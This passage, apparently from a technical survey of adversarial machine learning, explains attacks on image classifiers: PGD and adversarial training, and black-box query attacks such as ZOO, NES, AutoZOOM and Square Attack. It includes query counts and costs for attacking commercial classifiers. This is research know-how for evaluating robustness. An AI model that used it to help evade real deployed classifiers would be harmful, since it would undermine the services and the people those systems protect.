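When the attacks could change ten of an image's 1,024 pixels, GRS fooled the CIFAR-10 network on almost every image, while the greedy attack failed on more than a third. σ-zero did worse in this test than in its own paper, where it beat the members of sparse-AutoAttack in 17 of 18 comparisons. Cinà and colleagues counted each colour channel separately and used 1,000 steps, whereas the GRS test counted whole pixels and allowed 10,000 steps, and both differences may matter.

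Checking each change before keeping it had the largest effect of any part of GRS. Without this check, GRS accepted every proposed swap, much as JSMA keeps every change it makes, and its failure rate on CIFAR-10 images with five changed pixels rose from 6.0% to 17.5%.

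## How does projected gradient descent find a strong perturbation of bounded size?

PGD repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size, recomputes the gradient each time, and moves the input back whenever it leaves the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues arrived at it from the defender's side, by asking how to train a network that resists every perturbation within a given limit. They wrote this as a min-max problem:

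min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, and E is the average over inputs x with true labels y. The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack problem, with the weights held fixed. The outer minimisation is the defence, which chooses weights so that even the worst allowed perturbation does little damage. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied them from 1939 onwards.

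If the inner maximum, the largest loss any allowed change can produce, is small enough for some input, the model is safe at that input. This maximum is hard to find, and training against an attack that falls well short of it produces a model that resists only weak attacks. FGSM exactly maximises a linear approximation of the loss, while PGD updates the approximation at each step.

### The update and the projection

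From a starting point x⁰ in the allowed region, each step computes

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces any point outside the region with the nearest point inside it. The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be a more accurate name. (It descends the negative of the loss.)

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had already described this loop, without a random start, as the "basic iterative method". The method started at the original image and changed each pixel by 1 per step on the 0-to-255 scale. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is enough to reach the edge of the region. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the method fooled Inception v3 more often than FGSM for ε below 48.

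Projecting onto an L∞ ball means clipping each feature separately. With ε = 0.15, a feature that started at 0.9 may end between 0.75 and 1, where the upper limit comes from the valid range [0, 1]. For an L2 ball, if the length of the whole change δ exceeds ε, the attacker multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shortens it to length ε and keeps its direction. Clipping to the valid range afterwards cannot push the input out of the ball, because the original input was valid and clipping can only shrink each feature's change.

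The best direction for a step also depends on the norm. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes the usual rule of taking the steepest step for the given norm. For L∞ this is the sign of the gradient, and for L2 it is the gradient divided by its length. On the toy model with an L2 budget of 0.2, sign steps stop just short of the boundary (a margin of −0.09), while steps along the gradient cross it (+0.02).

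### Three small steps or one large one

With an L∞ budget of 0.15 and steps of 0.05, PGD moves the toy input across the boundary in three steps:

| Step | Input | Margin in favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.20, 0.50, 0.60) | −0.90 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.55, 0.55) | −0.55 |
| 2 | (0.30, 0.60, 0.50) | −0.20 |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.65, 0.45) | +0.15 |

A fourth step would move the point to (0.40, 0.70, 0.40), and the projection would return it to (0.35, 0.65, 0.45). FGSM reaches the same point in one step, using one gradient instead of PGD's three. PGD gains nothing here because the toy model has the same gradient everywhere, and iteration helps only when the gradient changes along the way.

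Adding a ReLU to the model makes the gradient depend on the input. ReLUs are common units in neural networks whose output is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. Suppose this one subtracts 6 · max(0, x2 − 0.57) from the margin. It is off at the original input, so the first gradient is still (4, 1, −2) and FGSM still moves to (0.35, 0.65, 0.45). But the margin there is now −0.33, so FGSM fails.

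PGD takes the same first two steps as before, which bring x2 to 0.60. This is past the threshold, where raising x2 lowers the margin. The third step uses the gradient at this new point, so it lowers x2 to 0.55 while still raising x1 and lowering x3. PGD ends at (0.35, 0.55, 0.45) with a margin of +0.05, and the model predicts B.

If the attack continued, a fourth step would take x2 back to 0.60 and the margin to −0.08, and a fifth would undo that. With a fixed step of 0.05, the attack never reaches the best value, 0.57. An attacker can keep the best input found so far or shrink the step over time.

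Real networks behave more like the second model. Mądry and colleagues found perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which FGSM cannot produce. In the examples they plotted, FGSM's direction sometimes raised the loss faster near the original image, but PGD's direction always led to a higher loss by the edge of the region.

### Choosing the step size

The steps must be long enough in total to reach the edge of the region. This requires at least ε from the original input and can require up to 2ε from a random start, because a feature may begin at the opposite edge. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with ε = 0.3, so each feature could move up to 0.4, which is enough to reach an edge from the original value but not to cross from one edge to the other. On CIFAR-10, they used 7 or 20 steps of 2 with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, for a total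 of 14 or 40.

If the steps are too short, the attack tests a smaller budget than the researchers report. This happened with some standard step sizes in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023). In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which used normalised tabular data, ten-step PGD was weaker than a single FGSM step. The researchers had set the step size α to 0.01, the largest budget divided by the number of steps. At that size, a feature reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps move it in the same direction, so it falls short if its gradient changes sign even once. PGD grew stronger as they increased α and overtook FGSM when α reached 0.05.

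*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared step sizes from ε down to ε/75 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each attack ran for 150 steps from each of ten random starts, and the best result was kept. For L2, a step of ε/4 was the best or close to it on every model. For L∞, ε/10 did best on average.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) report in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that the standard recipe, which uses sign steps with a fixed α of around ε/10 and the cross-entropy loss, was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over the previous year. They prefer to start with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each feature, and to cut the step size tenfold halfway through the run and again after three quarters.

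Running a badly tuned attack for longer doesn't necessarily help. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum (each step keeps part of the previous one) for 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained networks, using seven fixed step sizes. The loss tended to level off below the value that their own variant, AutoPGD, reached by halving the step size when progress stalled. An attack whose loss has levelled off may therefore have missed a higher maximum.

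### Random starts and restarts

PGD usually begins at a random point in the allowed region instead of at the original input. Attackers often run it several times from different points and count the input as misclassified if any run succeeds. Extra restarts can therefore lower the measured robust accuracy but not raise it.

Gowal and colleagues show that restarts can matter even for a linear model with three classes. In their single-feature example, raising the feature brings the model closer to predicting class 1 but can't change the prediction within the budget, while lowering it changes the prediction to class 2. An untargeted attack that raises the highest wrong logit moves in whichever direction increases that logit at its starting point, and this is the wrong direction for half of all starting points. At least one of two random starts therefore succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5², or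 75%.

Here too, the gradient changes along the way, because the strongest rival class switches from one side to the other even though each logit is linear. To see how common the problem is, Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. PGD with two starts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs for which an adversarial example existed, and on 92.39% of those for which only one of the two wrong classes was within reach.

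The MultiTargeted attack aims each restart at a different wrong class. In a linear model, the difference between two logits is also linear and has no local maxima below the global maximum, so the attack always succeeds if it tries every class. No such guarantee exists for deep networks, but adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 are close to linear around each image. On these networks, MultiTargeted with one restart per class beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts.

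### The shape of the loss

In the inner maximisation for a deep network, the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed region. Gradient steps lead only to a peak near the starting point, so they may miss the highest one. Mądry and colleagues investigated how much the choice of peak matters by running PGD from many starting points around the same image.

One experiment ran PGD 20 times per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10, against both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The loss rose steadily and levelled off after a few steps, and the final values were close together, especially on CIFAR-10. A second experiment took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each one until the loss stopped rising. The final losses again fell within a narrow range, with no outliers, and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks than on the ordinary ones.

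The runs ended at points about as far apart as two random points in the region, and their perturbations were nearly at right angles. The loss dipped in the middle of a straight line between two end points, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. The region therefore contains many perturbations that do roughly equal damage, and PGD doesn't need to find any particular one.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it measures loss, while an attacker cares about the predicted class. If the narrow range of losses includes the value at which the prediction flips, some starts will succeed and others will fail. The experiment with 100,000 starts also covers only ten images.

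### Training against the attack

Adversarial training uses PGD for the inner maximisation of the min-max problem and ordinary gradient-based training of the weights for the outer minimisation. For each batch of training images, the defender runs PGD against the current network and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. One random start per image is enough because the next pass through the data will use a new one.

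The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do, so it isn't obvious that training on adversarial examples lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem from optimisation. If the loss is smooth and the attacker has found the true maximum, a small step that lowers the loss at that maximum also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, since ReLUs have kinks and PGD finds only local maxima, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

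The protection gained from training depended heavily on the strength of the attack used. A large CIFAR-10 network trained against FGSM classified 95.1% of FGSM's images correctly, compared with 90.3% of unaltered images, but 0.0% of those produced by seven-step PGD. FGSM produces such a restricted set of changes that the network had learned to recognise them. Network size also mattered, as the smallest MNIST networks predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD.

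The table shows the accuracy of the best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD in 2017:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

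For comparison, with ordinary training, an MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM, and a CIFAR-10 network's fell from 95.2% to 3.5% under 20-step PGD. The defence therefore worked, but it lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight percentage points and still left more than half of the images open to attack. By 2020, the most robust CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested at this budget kept 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, their combination of four attacks, compared with 44.0% for the 2017 model.

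Testing with FGSM would have overstated the networks' accuracy under attack by 6 points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. Restarts also matter on MNIST, even though the final losses are similar. Going from 1 to 20 restarts lowered accuracy by 2.8 points with 40 steps and by 2.5 with 100.

### Is PGD the strongest attack that uses only gradients?

Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss will find significantly better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD resists all such "first-order" attacks. They compare this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if nobody with realistic computing power can break it, even if someone with unlimited power could. Nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients, so a guarantee against first-order attacks would cover many attacks. They acknowledge that much higher maxima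 could exist in isolated spots that PGD doesn't reach.

They released MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks as a public challenge, which gave others a chance to test the conjecture. Gowal and colleagues attacked both with far more computation:

| Attack on the released networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD as listed on the challenge's leaderboard | 89.62% (100 steps, 50 restarts) | 45.21% (20 steps, 10 restarts) |
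| Tuned PGD, same steps and restarts | 89.03% | 45.18% |
| Tuned PGD, 1,000 steps | 88.21% (1,800 restarts) | 44.51% (180 restarts) |
| MultiTargeted combined with PGD | 88.36% | 44.03% |

Taking 360 times as many gradient steps lowered accuracy on MNIST by 1.4 points, and taking 900 times as many lowered it on CIFAR-10 by 0.7 points. Changing the loss lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by another half a point. The original accuracy estimates were slightly too high, but no attack in the table came close to breaking either network.

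Gowal and colleagues say restarts matter on MNIST because this network is far from linear around each image. Mądry and colleagues had found that the first layer of their robust MNIST networks used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which ignored pixels below a certain brightness. A small change to an ignored pixel doesn't affect the output, so the gradient for that pixel is zero. This is probably part of the reason restarts matter, because an attack that starts in such a flat area has no gradient to follow.

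These results support the conjecture for two networks, both adversarially trained with PGD. Most of the attacks used to test it were variants of PGD, so the results are weaker evidence about gradient methods that work very differently. The conjecture also doesn't cover attacks that don't use gradients, which can succeed where PGD fails if a model's gradients are misleading. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack and arguably the most powerful first-order one.

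### How many steps and restarts are enough?

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, studied what happens during a PGD run instead of looking only at the result. Durgule trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST in three ways: on ordinary images, and with adversarial training at ε = 0.1 and at ε = 0.2. PGD then attacked 3,000 correctly classified images per model, with 20 steps of ε/4 from a single random start. Durgule recorded the loss at each step, the similarity between successive gradients, and the step at which the model first made a mistake. A separate test on all 10,000 test images, with three restarts, measured robust accuracy:

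| Training | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The model trained at ε = 0.1 lost nearly all its robustness when the perturbation budget doubled, so a model that resists PGD at one budget may not resist it at a larger one.

Durgule concludes that loss curves do not measure robustness, but the evidence for this is weak. The two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves (their average final losses were 0.388 and 0.440) and a 60-point difference in robust accuracy, but the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1 and the 60-point difference is at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the difference is only 2.3 points, so we should expect similar curves. The finding about gradients is better supported. At ε = 0.1, where the models were almost equally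 robust, the average similarity between successive gradients at the start of the attack was 0.76 for one model and 0.20 for the other (1 means the same direction).

According to Durgule, the most informative measure was the step at which a model first misclassified an image. The ordinary model usually failed after one step, while the model trained at ε = 0.2 still classified many images correctly after all 20. At ε = 0.1, however, this measure does little to distinguish the two adversarially trained models. Of the images they originally classified correctly, they still classified about 85% and 89% correctly, even with three restarts.

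The loss levelled off before step 20 at both budgets, so twenty steps of ε/4 seem sufficient for this small network. But Durgule never varied the number of steps or restarts, and the average loss can be flat while a few images are still close to failing. The record of when each image is first misclassified is a better check. If images are still failing in the last few steps, the attack should run for longer.

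Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, varied the number of steps and found that it can greatly change the result. They tested 42 pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn images into features, and added a simple linear classifier to each. The attack had an L2 budget of 0.25 and used five restarts for each of two step sizes. An encoder called ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 60.1% of its originally correct images after 10 steps, but only 8.4% after 200. The same increase in steps lowered the figure for DINO ViT-S/16 by only 2 percentage points, but 17 of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points.

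Different budgets explain the apparent inconsistency with the rapid levelling off that Mądry and colleagues saw. Huang and colleagues chose a budget small enough for many images to survive a short attack, which leaves room for a longer attack to do more damage. At the larger budgets in the 2017 experiments, ordinary networks fail almost completely within a few steps.

PGD seems to need fewer steps against adversarially trained networks. In a separate test by Huang and colleagues, four robust encoders did no worse against 200 steps than against 10, though the perturbation budget was small for such models. *MemLoss* (2025) also found that extra steps and restarts barely lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at the usual budget of 8/255.

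Running every test with 200 steps took Huang and colleagues 41 GPU-hours, compared with about 2 for 10 steps. The 10-step accuracy did not predict which encoders would collapse (the rank correlation was −0.006). A quantity they call drift was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later loss of accuracy. Drift is how much further 10-step PGD lowers the margin than a single step does, divided by the drop that the original gradient predicts. In the linear toy model the drift is zero, because PGD and FGSM reach the same point. In the version with the ReLU, FGSM lowers the margin of the correct class by 0.57 and PGD by 0.95, while the gradient predicts 1.05, so the drift is 0.36.

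Researchers can therefore use drift to identify which models need a longer attack. If Huang and colleagues had run the 200-step test on only the 11 encoders with the highest drift, they would have found 11 of the 17 that lost at least 20 points. Choosing the 11 with the highest 10-step accuracy would have found 5.

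## How does zeroth-order optimisation attack a model it can only query?

PGD needs gradients, which a black-box attacker can't compute. In ZOO, the attacker estimates them by changing features slightly and recording how the model's scores change. "Zeroth-order" means that the optimisation uses only a function's values, not its gradient. The approach needs almost no changes to work on small images, but large images require a very large number of queries, and much of the later research has tried to reduce that number.

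### Log probabilities instead of logits

ZOO keeps the Carlini–Wagner objective, the squared L2 change plus c times a penalty, but that penalty depends on logits. Few services reveal those, so Chen and colleagues use the logarithms of the output probabilities. For a target class t, the penalty becomes

f(x, t) = max( max over i ≠ t of log F_i(x) − log F_t(x), −κ )

Here F_i(x) is the probability of class i. In an untargeted attack, the inner difference becomes the log probability of the original class minus the highest log probability among the other classes.

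Chen and colleagues chose logarithms because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, which makes changes in the rest hard to detect. Replacing logits with log probabilities loses nothing, because softmax makes each log probability equal to the logit minus a term that is the same for every class, and this term cancels when one log probability is subtracted from another. In the toy model, the probabilities of A and B are 0.711 and 0.289, and their logarithms differ by 0.9, as do the logits. An attacker who can read every probability to enough decimal places can therefore compute the penalty that worked best for Carlini and Wagner.

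### Differences instead of gradients

To estimate the derivative for feature i, the attacker queries the model twice, once with the feature slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered:

ĝ_i = ( f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i) ) / 2h

The vector e_i is 1 for feature i and 0 elsewhere, and Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001. The error of this symmetric difference shrinks with the square of h. One more query, at x itself, gives an estimate of the second derivative:

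ĥ_i = ( f(x + h·e_i) − 2f(x) + f(x − h·e_i) ) / h²

The value f(x) is the same for every feature, so the attacker needs to query it only once per round.

In the toy model, f starts at 0.9. Raising x1 from 0.2 to 0.2001 lowers f to 0.8996, and lowering x1 to 0.1999 raises it to 0.9004. The difference, −0.0008, divided by 0.0002 gives −4, the true derivative. However, a service that rounds probabilities to three decimals would return 0.711 and 0.289 for both queries, making the estimate zero. With a step of h = 0.01, the rounded probabilities differ, and the estimate is −3.9. A larger h therefore helps when the outputs are coarsely rounded.

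Estimating a full gradient takes two queries per feature, which is 1,568 for an MNIST image and 536,406 for Inception v3. ZOO uses coordinate descent instead. In each round the attacker picks some features at random, estimates their derivatives and updates those features straight away. Chen and colleagues used 128 features per round, a batch size that suits a graphics processor, so each round takes 256 queries.

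They tried two rules for turning the estimates into an update. The first uses Adam, with separate running averages for each feature:

M_i ← 0.9·M_i + 0.1·ĝ_i

v_i ← 0.999·v_i + 0.001·ĝ_i²

The feature then changes by −η·M̂_i/√v̂_i, where η is the step size and the hats mark a correction for the averages starting at zero. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The first time Adam updates a feature, M̂_i/√v̂_i is 1 or −1, so the feature moves by η however steep the slope is.

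The other rule is Newton's method, which changes the feature by −η·ĝ_i/ĥ_i, or by −η·ĝ_i if the second derivative isn't positive. Adam was usually faster and produced smaller changes. Numerical error may partly explain this. If each value of f is off by one ten-millionth, roughly the precision of a 32-bit number, the first-derivative estimate can be off by 0.001 and the second-derivative estimate by 40.

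When Newton's method is applied to the toy model, each second derivative of the objective is 2. This comes entirely from the squared distance, because f is linear until the attack succeeds. With η = 1, a single round on all three features changes the input by (2c, 0.5c, −c). It takes seven queries, two per feature and one at the starting point. For c = 0.05, the change has length 0.115 and the model still predicts A. For c = 0.086, the change is (0.172, 0.043, −0.086), with length 0.197, and the model predicts B by a margin of 0.003. The attacker gets this close to the smallest possible change, which has length 0.196, without seeing the weights. Real networks are nonlinear, so the attack needs many rounds, and the attacker still has to find a good c. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues tried up to nine values by bisection, starting from 0.01.

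ZOO clipped pixels on MNIST to keep them between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution also enforces this range, but it is almost flat near both ends, where most MNIST pixels lie, so the estimated derivatives vanished there. ZOO kept the substitution on CIFAR-10, where the attack converged faster with it.

### Results on small images, and substitute models

When Chen and colleagues published ZOO, attackers who could only query a model usually built a substitute for it. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Mahmood and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, describes how the attacker uses the target to label some images, trains a separate model on those labels, and then uses that model for a transfer attack.

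Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with this approach and with the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. Their substitute had the same architecture as the target and started from 150 test images, which they expanded in five rounds by using the substitute's Jacobian to make new ones. They attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.4 and with the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 20. The untargeted tests used 200 images per dataset, and the targeted tests used 100 images with all nine wrong classes. The table shows success rates, with the average L2 change in brackets:

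| Attack | MNIST, any wrong class | MNIST, chosen class | CIFAR-10, any wrong class | CIFAR-10, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box Carlini–Wagner | 100% (1.48) | 100% (2.01) | 100% (0.18) | 100% (0.38) |
| ZOO with Adam | 100% (1.50) | 98.9% (1.99) | 100% (0.20) | 96.8% (0.40) |
| ZOO with Newton | 100% (1.52) | 98.9% (2.06) | 100% (0.24) | 97.0% (0.54) |
| Substitute and FGSM | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |
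| Substitute and Carlini–Wagner | 33.3% (3.61) | 26.7% (5.27) | 25.3% (2.97) | 5.3% (5.74) |

With Adam, ZOO nearly matched the white-box attack, and its changes were at most 11% larger. It took between 1.4 and 4 minutes per image, 3 to 25 times as long as the white-box attack. Hiding the weights of these networks therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker with unlimited queries.

The comparison with substitutes is less conclusive. ZOO was far more reliable, but it needs new queries for each image, whereas an attacker who has used queries to train a substitute can then attack any number of images. Chen and colleagues also argued that substitutes don't scale to ImageNet, because training one large enough would take too many queries. Attackers can now skip the training and use public ImageNet networks as substitutes. The strongest attack of this kind tested in *Score-based Black-box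 Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lowered the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet networks from 89.4% to 17.7% without querying them.

### Making the attack work on large images

At 128 features per round, the attacker needs almost 2,100 rounds to update every feature of an Inception v3 image once. Chen and colleagues added four devices to deal with this:

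- **A smaller search space.** The attacker optimises a change of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers and enlarges it to 299 × 299 × 3 by interpolation before adding it to the image. This leaves 3,072 numbers to optimise instead of 268,203, and the image itself keeps its full resolution.
- **Gradual enlargement.** A coarse change may not be able to fool the model. When progress stalls, the attacker moves to a finer grid, such as 64 × 64 × 3, and continues from the enlarged version of the current change.
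- **Importance sampling.** The attacker divides the image into 8 × 8 regions and picks features more often in regions where the pixels have already changed most. These tend to lie near the main object.
- **Resetting Adam.** Once the attack first succeeds, the attacker clears Adam's running averages. On a 128 × 128 × 3 grid, a feature's turn comes only about once in 384 rounds, so its averages are badly out of date. They keep pushing towards the target class when the only remaining task is to shrink the change.

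An untargeted test on 150 ImageNet images used only the first device, with c fixed at 10 and a limit of 1,500 rounds. ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of the images, compared with 100% for the white-box attack, and its average L2 change was 1.20, about three times the white-box attack's 0.37. Chen and colleagues expected more rounds to raise the success rate and reduce the size of the changes.

For a targeted test they chose a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed. Inception v3 gave "bagel" a probability of 97.0%, and the target, "grand piano", 0.0006%. The attacker moved to the 64 × 64 grid after 2,000 rounds and to the 128 × 128 grid after 10,000. Chen and colleagues ran the attack for 20,000 rounds, about 260 minutes, and then repeated it with one device removed each time:

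| Version | First success (round) | Final L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| All devices | 15,227 | 3.43 |
| Without gradual enlargement | None | – |
| Without importance sampling | 17,403 | 3.63 |
| Without resetting Adam | 15,227 | 3.48 |

Gradual enlargement was essential for this image. Importance sampling saved about 2,200 rounds, and resetting Adam made the final change 1.6% smaller. These results come from one difficult image, so the effects may differ in size on others.

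The bagel result also shows that an attack can succeed with very low confidence. The network finally gave "grand piano" a probability of just over 0.6%, the highest of the thousand classes. With κ = 0, ZOO stops at the decision boundary. A system that rejected uncertain predictions would have rejected this one.

### What the attack costs in queries

Chen and colleagues counted rounds and derivative estimates, noting that 1,500 rounds on Inception v3 involve 192,000 estimates, fewer than the image has features. Each estimate takes two queries, so the limit was 384,000 queries per image, fewer than a single full gradient would need. The attack on the bagel image first succeeded after 15,227 rounds of 256 queries each, or about 3.9 million queries, and the full run took 5.1 million.

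Attacks on small images also took many queries. Each MNIST attack ran for up to 3,000 rounds, or 768,000 queries, per value of c, and tried up to nine values, for a maximum of 6.9 million queries. The real totals were lower because each run stopped once the loss had gone 100 rounds without improving.

An attacker may have to pay for each query. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites a commercial image classifier that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, 384,000 queries would cost about $900, and the attack on the bagel image about $9,300. A service could also notice or block millions of nearly identical images.

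### Random directions

Ilyas and colleagues reduced the cost by changing all the features at once. Their method is called NES, after natural evolution strategies, a family of optimisers that don't need gradients. The attacker draws n random vectors u_k from a normal distribution and computes

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ_k [ P(x + σu_k) − P(x − σu_k) ] · u_k

where P is the probability of the target class and σ is a small constant. Each pair of queries measures the slope along one direction, and the attacker weights that direction by its slope. The weighted directions average out to approximately the true gradient.

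The toy model, where the gradient of f is (−4, −1, 2), shows why. Along the direction (1, 1, 1) the slope is −4 − 1 + 2 = −3, which gives the estimate (−3, −3, −3), with the wrong sign for x3. The directions (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) give the estimates (−7, −7, 7), (−1, 1, −1) and (−5, 5, 5). The four estimates average to exactly the gradient, (−4, −1, 2).

This took eight queries, while testing the features one by one takes six, so random directions are no better at finding the exact gradient. They help because an attacker with an L∞ limit doesn't need the exact gradient. After 50 pairs of queries on Inception v3, an attacker who tests single features knows which way to move 50 of them, or 0.02%. An attacker who averages 50 random directions has a guess for every feature. Each guess is barely better than a coin toss, but if the derivatives follow a bell curve, a small step that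 moves all the features by the same amount achieves about √(50/268,203), or 1.4%, of what the correct signs would, roughly 70 times as much as testing single features. For an L2 step of fixed length, the two methods do equally well on average.

Ilyas and colleagues used these estimates in PGD, with an L∞ budget of 0.05, against Inception v3 with random target classes. They also attacked the same network while hiding some of its outputs:

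| What the attacker can read | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of every class | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last row is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000. When the attacker can read only the top class and its probability, the original image gives no information about the target class. The attack therefore starts from an image of the target class and gradually blends in the original, while keeping the target as the top class. When the attacker can read only the label, it adds random noise to the current image many times and uses how often the target remains the top class as a substitute for its probability. This sampling multiplies the number of queries by more than 50.

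Ilyas and colleagues report that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than ZOO. Part of the reduction comes from an easier goal. NES stops at the first success that changes no feature by more than 0.05, and changing every feature by that much gives an L2 length of about 26. ZOO minimises the L2 change, which ended at 3.4 even on the bagel.

### Smaller spaces and reused information

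Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, kept ZOO's objective and combined random directions with a smaller search space. Their estimate uses a single random vector u of length 1:

g = b · ( f(x + βu) − f(x) ) / β · u

A step therefore takes two queries instead of ZOO's 256. After the first success, the attacker averages several directions per step to make the change smaller. The attacker searches a compressed space, and a decoder turns each point in it into a full-sized change. The decoder is either simple image enlargement, as in ZOO, or part of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and restore them. The attacker trains the autoencoder in advance on unrelated images, without querying the target.

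On average, AutoZOOM needed at least 93% fewer queries than ZOO to succeed, or to reach the same L2 change, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The autoencoder saved more queries than simple enlargement. Tu and colleagues support the design with a bound on the error of the estimate, but the bound explains little because, at their recommended setting, it allows a squared error of about four times the squared length of the gradient. Guessing zero would give a squared error equal to that squared length. The argument for a smaller space is stronger, since known convergence rates for this kind of optimisation get worse as the number of dimensions grows.

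ZOO and NES carry some information from one step to the next, through Adam's averages and momentum, but they make each new gradient estimate from fresh queries alone. This is wasteful, because the gradient usually changes little between steps. An attack called Bandits keeps a running guess v and corrects it with two queries at a time. Chen, Cheng and colleagues write the correction as

v ← v + h · [ S(x + η(v + ζu)) − S(x + η(v − ζu)) ] / (ηζ) · u

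where S is the score that the attacker wants to raise, u is a random direction and h, η and ζ are constants. If leaning the guess towards u gives a higher score than leaning it away, the guess moves towards u. The input then takes a step along the signs of v.

*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) introduces ZoVH, which stores the query directions and outputs from the last few rounds and uses all of them to estimate both the gradient and the second derivatives. On an MNIST network, ZoVH needed 403 rounds on average to produce a successful attack, compared with 1,629 for a basic random-direction method. (The paper calls that baseline "Vanilla ZOO", but it isn't the attack of Chen and colleagues.) Reusing queries without second derivatives took 538 rounds, and using second derivatives without reusing queries took 536. Second derivatives can therefore help a black-box attack,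 even though Newton's method did worse than Adam in the original ZOO.

### Random search

An attacker can also attack a model without estimating its gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) divides score-based attacks into those that estimate gradients and those that use random search. A random search attack proposes a change, queries the model and keeps the change only if the score improves. SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) does this with one direction at a time from a fixed set, such as single pixels, and tries a step forwards and a step backwards.

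Square Attack changes whole blocks of pixels. In the L∞ version that Mahmood and colleagues describe, the attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering a colour channel by the full budget ε. With each further query, the attacker tests a square at a random position, with every channel in it shifted by either +ε or −ε from the original. Convolutional networks are especially sensitive to square patches.

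A nearly linear model is weakest at the edge of the budget, so it makes sense to push every pixel there. In the toy model with ε = 0.15, suppose the attacker starts with the worst choice of signs, (−, −, +), where the margin is −1.95. Flipping the sign for x1 raises the margin to −0.75, then flipping x2 raises it to −0.45, and flipping x3 raises it to +0.15, so the model predicts B. Each proposed flip takes one query, and the attacker needs no derivatives.

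On ImageNet networks, Square Attack failed less often than Bandits and used significantly fewer queries. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its success rate was similar to that of white-box PGD. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that Square Attack needs a few dozen queries, compared with thousands for attacks that can read only labels. These figures are for easy conditions, where any wrong class counts and the attacker may use the whole L∞ budget, so they are not directly comparable with ZOO's 384,000 queries. Because random search doesn't follow gradients, it is also useful for checking defences that distort them. *Random Logit Scaling* names BruSLe (2024) as the leading score-based method for attackers who want to change as few pixels as possible. BruSLe uses a Bayesian model to learn which pixels are worth changing.

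### Patches instead of resizing

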